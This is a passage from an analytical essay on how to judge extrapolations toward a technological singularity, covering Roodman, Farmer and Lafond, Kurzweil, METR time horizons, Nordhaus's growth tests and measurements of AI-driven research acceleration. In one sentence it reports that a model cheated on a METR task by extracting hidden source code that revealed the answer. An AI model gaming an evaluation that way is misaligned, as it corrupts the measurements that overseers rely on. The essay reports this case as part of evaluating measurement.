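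He also checked how well the model predicted each observation from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the simulated range, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with the earlier pattern. That counts against a suggestion in Alexander's essay that growth in that period simply followed the same hyperbola as before. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the simulated range.

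Roodman's simpler straight-line version, which also puts the singularity in 2047, has output reaching $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two points imply that output should have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. By 2026, growth on the line is about 8.5 percent a year. Each further year of ordinary growth makes 2047 less believable, while a sustained rise towards that rate would be evidence that the acceleration had returned.

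The model's assumptions about resources matter more than its date. In the abstract of his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman reports that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability in the long run, rather than the steady growth rich countries have had for about a century, and that the range of credible futures is wide. He presents 2047 as a result of the simpler model, not as a date to plan for.

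## What makes an extrapolation rigorous?

The 1960 population forecast had a formula, a date and two thousand years of data behind it, and its curve still failed within a few decades. A good fit to the past is therefore not enough. A rigorous extrapolation has eight parts, which a reader can look for long before the forecast comes due:

1. The forecaster predicts a quantity that other people can measure, such as the price of solar panels per watt.
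2. The forecaster decides which data to include before seeing how they affect the answer.
3. The forecaster gives a reason for the trend to continue, such as a known way of making transistors smaller.
4. The forecaster fits rival curves to the same data and reports how they compare.
5. The forecaster runs a hindcast, using only the older data to predict the newer data and then measuring the errors.
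6. The forecast has an error band that widens with distance.
7. The forecaster states the conditions under which the forecast holds.
8. The forecaster names a result that would be reason enough to give it up.

The order matters because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. Without a measured quantity, for example, there is nothing to hindcast.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, includes several of these parts in a few paragraphs. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's time horizons and extends it to a workday, a 40-hour week, a 167-hour month and a 2,000-hour year. It leaves out any model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours, following METR's rule. It refits the line to 10,000 random selections of the models to get a range of dates. It also checks how well a line fitted to the earlier models predicts the later ones, and its dates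 are explicitly conditional on the trend continuing.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide an error band should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Forecasting this way is more cautious than fitting a straight line to the data and assuming that costs will return to it after a bad year.

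To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average of the last m yearly changes and continued it from the latest cost. The expected squared error, in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a small error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. A longer record shrinks this term. The first factor accounts for having to estimate K too. The table gives the typical error, the square root of the formula, in units of K.

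| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of their price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, and K was 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, so the central forecast is 0.82 · e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The second bracket is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by K gives an error of 0.76 in the logarithm.

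That error is too small because shocks tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this increases it to about 1.03. A band of two standard errors then extends from 2 cents to $1.18. The correction raises the estimated chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 from just over 1 percent to about 5 percent.

The reason to trust this band is that Farmer and Lafond tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting past years using only earlier data. They took 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester and Japanese beer, and made forecasts from every possible starting year, using only the previous six years of costs. Across 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the corrected formula predicted. More than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast, although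 fewer technologies had records long enough to check.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Their hindcasts therefore show how steadily technologies improve once they have a record of improvement, but can't be used to predict whether a new one will improve at all. The 53 remaining technologies also differ from AI in a way that matters for singularity forecasts, because none of them did a large share of the research on its own successors, as many of those forecasts expect AI to do. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, which is another reason for caution when extrapolating AI progress.

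*The Customer Is the Builder* probably gives too narrow a range of dates. It redraws its line from different selections of models, which shows how uncertain the slope is but leaves out the future shocks that the formula includes.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart lacks the first part, a quantity that other people can measure. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis showed the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence that evolution and technology form a single accelerating process.

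The physicist Theodore Modis objected that Kurzweil's case lacked scientific rigour, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). He also argued that a logistic curve fits such data better than an exponential one. On his curve, the growth of complexity should have peaked around 1990.

Deciding what counts as a milestone is a deeper problem. If a historian names two events between 10 and 100 years ago, two between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, the chart will show a straight line even if history never accelerated. Historians could easily produce this kind of list without meaning to, because they know far more about recent events than ancient ones.

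Accused of picking milestones to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They gave much the same line. This is a good answer to the charge, but modern people compiled all fifteen lists in hindsight, so the lists could share the same bias. Modis's alternative has this problem too, because he inferred the growth of complexity from the spacing of 28 milestones, and a different list would have given him a different peak.

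Kurzweil agreed that growth in any single technology eventually slows, following an S-curve, but argued that a new technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so that successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. New technologies have often taken over this way in computing. But we can't tell from past curves whether the next one will arrive on time, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect a successor.

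### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon starts from a measurement. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then gets the same instructions and tries each task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

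The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p. In the notation of a March 2026 note by METR (2026), it is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β says how steeply success falls with length. At 80 percent, the bracket equals one quarter. If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent therefore has a half-hour horizon at 80 percent. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found about this gap in METR's data, equal to two doublings.

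*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found the seven-month doubling time behind METR's forecast of month-long tasks. The forecast was conditional on the results carrying over to real software work. The paper also compared different curves and found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can greatly shift the estimated ceiling.

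By August 2025, later models were ahead of the line. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had also seen reasonable arguments for a much bigger jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but GPT-5 reached only two hours and 17 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) then enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although no AI model had changed. METR accepted that this can happen when it updates the tasks without a rigid selection rule, the second part on the list.

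The choice of starting year matters even more. The table shows three of METR's January 2026 growth rates extended from a single point, OpenAI's o3 model, which had a time horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon on 20 November 2026 | Horizon reaches a work month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 16 hours | September 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 44 hours | July 2027 |
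| Since 2024 | 89 days | 193 hours | November 2026 |

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The middle line's forecast was therefore close. The forecast from the longest record was too low by a factor of about two and a half, and the one from the most recent data was nearly five times too high. But METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, was consistent with horizons from 25 to 88 hours, and the new tasks differ from the ones behind the forecast, so the close match may be partly luck.

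The result fits Ge and colleagues' S-curve less well. Under that curve, the yearly gain should have shrunk after June 2025, but the best horizon rose by about three hours between April and late 2025, and then by roughly 35 hours over the following year.

### How solid is the scale?

Time horizons are estimates, as several problems showed that same year. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because too few of its 228 tasks were beyond the best models. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In June METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

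Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error is the same for every model, it shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a predicted date by about five months.

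Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the exponential trend, but they saw no reason to assume that time and difficulty will keep the same relation in tasks longer than the present ones. A forecast of month-long tasks relies on that assumption.

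### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs have neither. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee who doesn't know the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The November version included some tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

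OpenAI reported that, in its own research work, its agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Results varied widely by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing three quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

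The writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures show that the famous charts are badly misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated that extending METR's chart gave the best models of September 2026 an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times what OpenAI measured internally. That puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap arises because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index instead of taking a METR measurement. If the work week reported in November is a 50 percent horizon, dividing by the usual factor of four gives about 10 hours at 80 percent, still 50 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, his ratio fell to 33. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

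The gap is still too large to ignore. Success falls from 80 percent to about half when tasks become four times longer on METR's benchmark, but on OpenAI's own work they must become more than ten times longer. This suggests that length predicts success less well in real work, where agents also fail for other reasons. The trend in METR's benchmark has held up well, but the condition that Kwa and colleagues attached to their forecast is in doubt. A forecaster who still wants to apply the trend to real work should give a date by which OpenAI's 80 percent horizon will reach, say, two hours, and stop applying it if that forecast fails.

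### Did AI progress peak in 2024?

A paper from February 2025 extrapolated in the opposite direction. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled AI development as several waves, each with its own logistic curve:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting level. For each wave, aᵢ is the ceiling, mᵢ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest, and wᵢ sets the duration. The model chains S-curves together, as Kurzweil does, but doesn't assume that another will follow. They put the midpoint of the current, third wave at 2024.46, or mid-June 2024, and expected the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough started a new one. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

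The model explains 99.96 percent of the variation in the data, compared with 94.5 percent for an exponential curve. But the data are running totals of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. A running total never falls and changes smoothly, so a formula with ten adjustable numbers can follow it closely. The data also end before the third wave's estimated midpoint. By the model's estimate, that wave had produced about 690 systems by 2023 and would eventually produce 1,665. The estimated ceiling therefore depends entirely on the first half of the curve, where a logistic is hardest to distinguish from other growth curves.

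Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise with counts of AI papers and again found a midpoint in 2024. This was a second fit to another growing count, though they called it cross-validation. They would have learned more from a hindcast, such as fitting the model to data up to 2015 and checking its predictions against the next eight years.

The forecast about the number of new systems could still be correct. The fitted curve peaks at about 96 a year in 2024, then falls to 91 in mid-2026 and 66 in 2030, so the decline would be hard to notice so far. But a minor image classifier adds as much to the count as a model that does a week of programming.

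The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, is a better measure of what AI can do. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch revised the index's statistical method in 2026, so small differences between scores from different months may mean little.

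The index shows no peak in 2024. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded from its study of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the doubling times of METR's public time horizons have become shorter since 2024, which also suggests acceleration.

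Jin and colleagues could reply that they never forecast capability, but then their curve wouldn't support their conclusion about the singularity, which depends on capability. They could also say that the reasoning models released since 2024 were the breakthrough that their forecast allowed for. They could have ruled out this defense only by defining a breakthrough in advance.

The index's points have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether going from 164 to 174 is a bigger advance than going from 140 to 150. The index can also fail to measure what employers care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

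### From a trend to a singularity

A forecast of solar prices can extend a record of past solar prices, but a singularity forecast has to extrapolate from some other quantity because there are no data on past singularities. The forecaster must then connect that quantity to a singularity. For example, even if METR's time horizon reaches a work year on schedule, the forecaster must still argue that an AI that completes year-long programming tasks half the time is more intelligent than people in Vinge's sense.

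The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides into three links. A higher score on Epoch's index must provide more research labour, the extra labour must increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must raise the score again. The second link could fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks the recent doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this worry but leaves open a later bottleneck. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

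The trend alone cannot show whether gains in capability will shrink or grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 percent gain leads to 20 percent more research labour but, because computing power is limited, only 10 percent more effective research. If that research produces a further gain of 8 percent, the next will be 6.4 percent, and all the gains will add up to about 50 percent. If it produces 12 percent instead, the next will be 14.4 percent, and each one after that will be larger still. Both cases start with the same 10 percent gain, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to measure how large a further gain each gain produces.

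## Which measurements could show a singularity approaching?

If machines were about to transform the economy, national statistics should show some sign of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year. Rich countries usually grow by about 2 percent. This definition leaves out superhuman minds, which were central to Vinge's idea, but it lets a statistical office determine whether a singularity has happened.

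### Why cheap computing need not bring fast growth

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not take off. Nordhaus explains that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Digital output can't replace food, and nearly everything also takes labour, energy and materials to produce.

His model has two inputs. Information capital, such as computers and software, improves quickly, and he lumps everything else together as labour:

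Y = F(A · K, L)

Here Y is output, K is the amount of information capital, A is how productive each unit of it is, and L is labour. People save a fixed share of output and turn it into new capital. Output then grows at the rate

g(Y) = α · [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) · g(L)

where g means "growth rate of" and α is capital's share of national income. If α shrinks towards zero, the fast-improving input stops mattering. If it climbs towards one, that input takes over.

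The elasticity of substitution determines whether α rises or falls. It measures how readily firms switch to an input that has become cheaper. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1 percent relative to wages. If firms then use 2 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2, and computing takes a larger share of their spending. If they use only 0.5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and computing's share falls.

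The table shows this for a hypothetical economy in which each input initially receives half of all income and the amount of labour is fixed. If information capital becomes X times as effective, output is (½ · X^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ) times its old level, where ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output is √X times its old level.

| Elasticity | Output when X = 1,000 | Output when X = 1,000,000 | Capital's share of income when X = 1,000 |
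|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | 97% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the second thousandfold improvement in computing adds almost nothing to output, but with an elasticity of 2, the growth rate keeps rising because information capital also produces more information capital. Nordhaus simulated this with an elasticity of only 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, and the growth rate exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Output in his model stays finite at every date because the growth rate rises exponentially, so this is a singularity only in the looser sense.

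Nordhaus also checked whether consumers could produce a similar effect by spending a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, they had instead shifted slightly away from those products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. Even a strong shift towards them could only have raised total growth towards the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

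### Six tests on US data

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above 1? | Estimates lie too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
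| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, although the share of computers and similar equipment has recently fallen | Positive |
| Are official figures hiding fast productivity growth? | No broad acceleration outside the technology industries up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If computers were improving much faster than the records show, the firms that buy them should appear to produce more and more from the same recorded inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of that.

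The two positive results are weak. Some economists think housing and measurement errors explain much of the rise in capital's share. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent. At the recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share in the United States would reach 80 percent around 2100. For information capital's share of all capital, the same extrapolation gives a date more than a century away.

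Nordhaus had already concluded in the 2015 version that "the Singularity is not near", and he kept that conclusion in the revision. Other versions of the paper also include tests of whether capital goods are getting much cheaper and whether wages are accelerating. Neither sign had appeared. In the simulation, wages eventually grow by 200 percent a year because total income grows explosively, even as labour's share of it shrinks toward zero. The journal version came out in 2021, but the evidence in the table stops by 2015, before modern large language models existed.

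Some of these indicators have moved since then. For the third quarter of 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported labour productivity growing at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and labour's share of output at 53.8 percent, the lowest since 1947. Both changes are in the direction Nordhaus said to look for. One quarter is weak evidence, though, and output per hour is a cruder measure than the one he used. If everything that doesn't go to labour goes to capital, capital's share was 46.2 percent. If that share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2097, only slightly sooner than he calculated.

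### Would the statistics give any warning?

Nordhaus gave an example of how his tests could miss a singularity. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it to none makes output per pilot infinite. A technology can therefore look like an ordinary labour-saving device until it removes the last person. Data from the years when computers could not replace a researcher or a manager may be a poor guide to the years when they can. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme intelligence explosions may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

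In the model, capital's share has to pass through 50, 60 and 70 percent on its way to 80, so economists would see it coming. How much warning they get depends on the elasticity and on how fast effective capital per worker grows. Going from 40 to 80 percent requires effective capital per worker to rise 36-fold if the elasticity is 2, and 7,776-fold if it is 1.25. If effective capital per worker grows by 10 percent a year, that takes 38 years at the higher elasticity and 94 at the lower. At 50 percent a year, it takes 9 or 22. Nordhaus also accepted that the elasticity can change and seemed to have risen lately, and a further rise would shorten the warning.

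Nordhaus's model also leaves out the process that singularity theorists care about most, in which research speeds up further research. It assumes that information technology improves at a fixed rate, however much research anyone does. Nordhaus knew of growth models that include this feedback, but he set them aside because productivity had not accelerated and because they did not account for discoveries becoming harder. However, AI companies employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, so their research could run at twice its old speed for a year before national accounts showed much effect. The earliest signs would therefore have to come from inside the companies.

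### The research feedback loop

A simple equation does allow for discoveries becoming harder:

S′/S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, for instance how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and S′/S is its growth rate. R is research effort and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy improvements run out.

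If AI does the research, so that R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate varies as S^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the table, λ is 0.6 in both cases and the first doubling of S takes a year.

| | λ/β = 0.8 | λ/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.11 years | 0.93 years |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 years | 0.54 years |
| First ten doublings together | 16.7 years | 7.5 years |
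| All doublings together | no limit | 14.9 years |

At 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better in under 17 years, which most people would find dramatic. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after 14.9 years, so something outside the formula has to stop the growth before then. Yet the second doubling takes only about nine weeks longer at 0.8 than at 1.2. Telling the two apart that early would require dating each doubling to within a few weeks, and no existing measure of AI software is that precise.

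Researchers therefore estimate the ratio from past data. When human effort and software both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that λ/β equals software's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effort. If companies increase their research effort by 25 percent a year and software improves by 30 percent a year, the ratio is 1.2. From such data, researchers at Epoch AI found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and a ratio above 1 for computer vision. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought took 1.2 as their central value for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to settle whether an explosion would happen.

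Scarce computing power could lower the ratio. AI companies bought far more chips while they were hiring more researchers, so some of the progress that seems to come from the extra researchers came from bigger experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling labour raises effort by only 41 percent, so a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the loop would die out.

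If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 0.5, as in the top row of the earlier table, unlimited AI labour would only double the research effort. Davidson has argued that AI researchers would adapt, for example by running smaller and better-chosen experiments, so a shortage of chips would limit progress only late. In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and computing power replaced each other easily in one version of their model, but not in another that used the same data and allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

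### What the companies have measured

Public benchmarks measure what AI can do, but not how much it is speeding up its own development. On CORE-Bench, for instance, a model has to rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, but adds that such scores can't show the size of this speedup.

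In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude had to choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Research consists largely of such choices, so this test measures research ability more directly than any count of code.

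The estimate that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 came from a larger exercise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) sets out how Anthropic made it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
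3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model graded how automated the work was, on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved.

The AL scale comes from Epoch AI. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request and people only supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, but AI was at least collaborating in more than 90 percent of it.

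One obvious weakness is that Claude is grading Claude, and a less obvious one is the cut-off. If many tasks were just below the "led" grade in February, a modest improvement in ability could have raised the share from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of tasks at every grade in both months. Epoch AI warns that even with a complete list of research tasks, someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each one.

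Two data points are also a weak basis for a trend. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If February's figure is taken as 1 percent, a straight line through the two points gives 51 percent in February 2027, while an S-curve gives 92 percent. The next few readings should show which is closer. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to the data, and warns that the figures would shift if AI companies agreed to slow down.

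A share of tasks doesn't measure how fast research is moving. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate that speed from code output. Anthropic had reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic's later figures make hard to believe. By the third quarter, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024. The two figures may count different things, but nothing else suggests that research became five times faster over one summer.

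METR's investigation at Anthropic avoids the problem by measuring results instead of effort. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found scores since October 2025 rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

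Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone accounts for a speed about 1.7 times the old one. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes the result harder to dismiss as confirmation bias.

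The delay in reporting is less encouraging. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is a long wait for a warning if research can double its speed within a year. CSET adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

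### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Some sceptics accept that AI can speed up research but doubt that this could lead to runaway growth. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but gives five reasons to doubt that it will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

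He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The mere possibility of such growth is not enough reason to believe in it. The principle applies less strongly to Vinge's singularity, which needs only minds greater than ours, and even less to a claim that research will go several times faster. The amount of evidence needed depends on how many doublings the forecast requires.

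Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Research productivity in chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by adding more people and money. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

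The feedback equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and this rules out an explosion only if β is large enough relative to λ. Thorstad's chip example fits poorly with his argument. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or only 4.2 doublings, so λ/β is about 5. At that ratio, chip progress would have exploded if each better chip had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, even though the research was getting much harder. Software research may well have lower returns than chip research.

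His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous and the rest don't speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Anthropic's index. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. METR's central estimate is higher, so if both figures are right, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people still lead.

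A tenfold limit on the speedup of research rules out an infinite speedup, but would still let a company do ten years of research in one. The most important measurement is the share of research time that AI cannot shorten, such as time spent waiting for an experiment to finish. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

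Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Nordhaus had considered a similar objection and was unimpressed, because the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Software can also improve without new chips. Both men can be right, because the limits exist but may still be far away. To settle the matter for software, researchers would need to know how close today's algorithms are to the best possible ones, which nobody knows for AI as a whole.

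Thorstad observes that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power brought roughly linear gains. But the gains in chess and Go are linear in Elo ratings, which use a logarithmic scale. A better test would measure how much more research a system gets done when its software improves by a tenth, rather than how intelligent it becomes.

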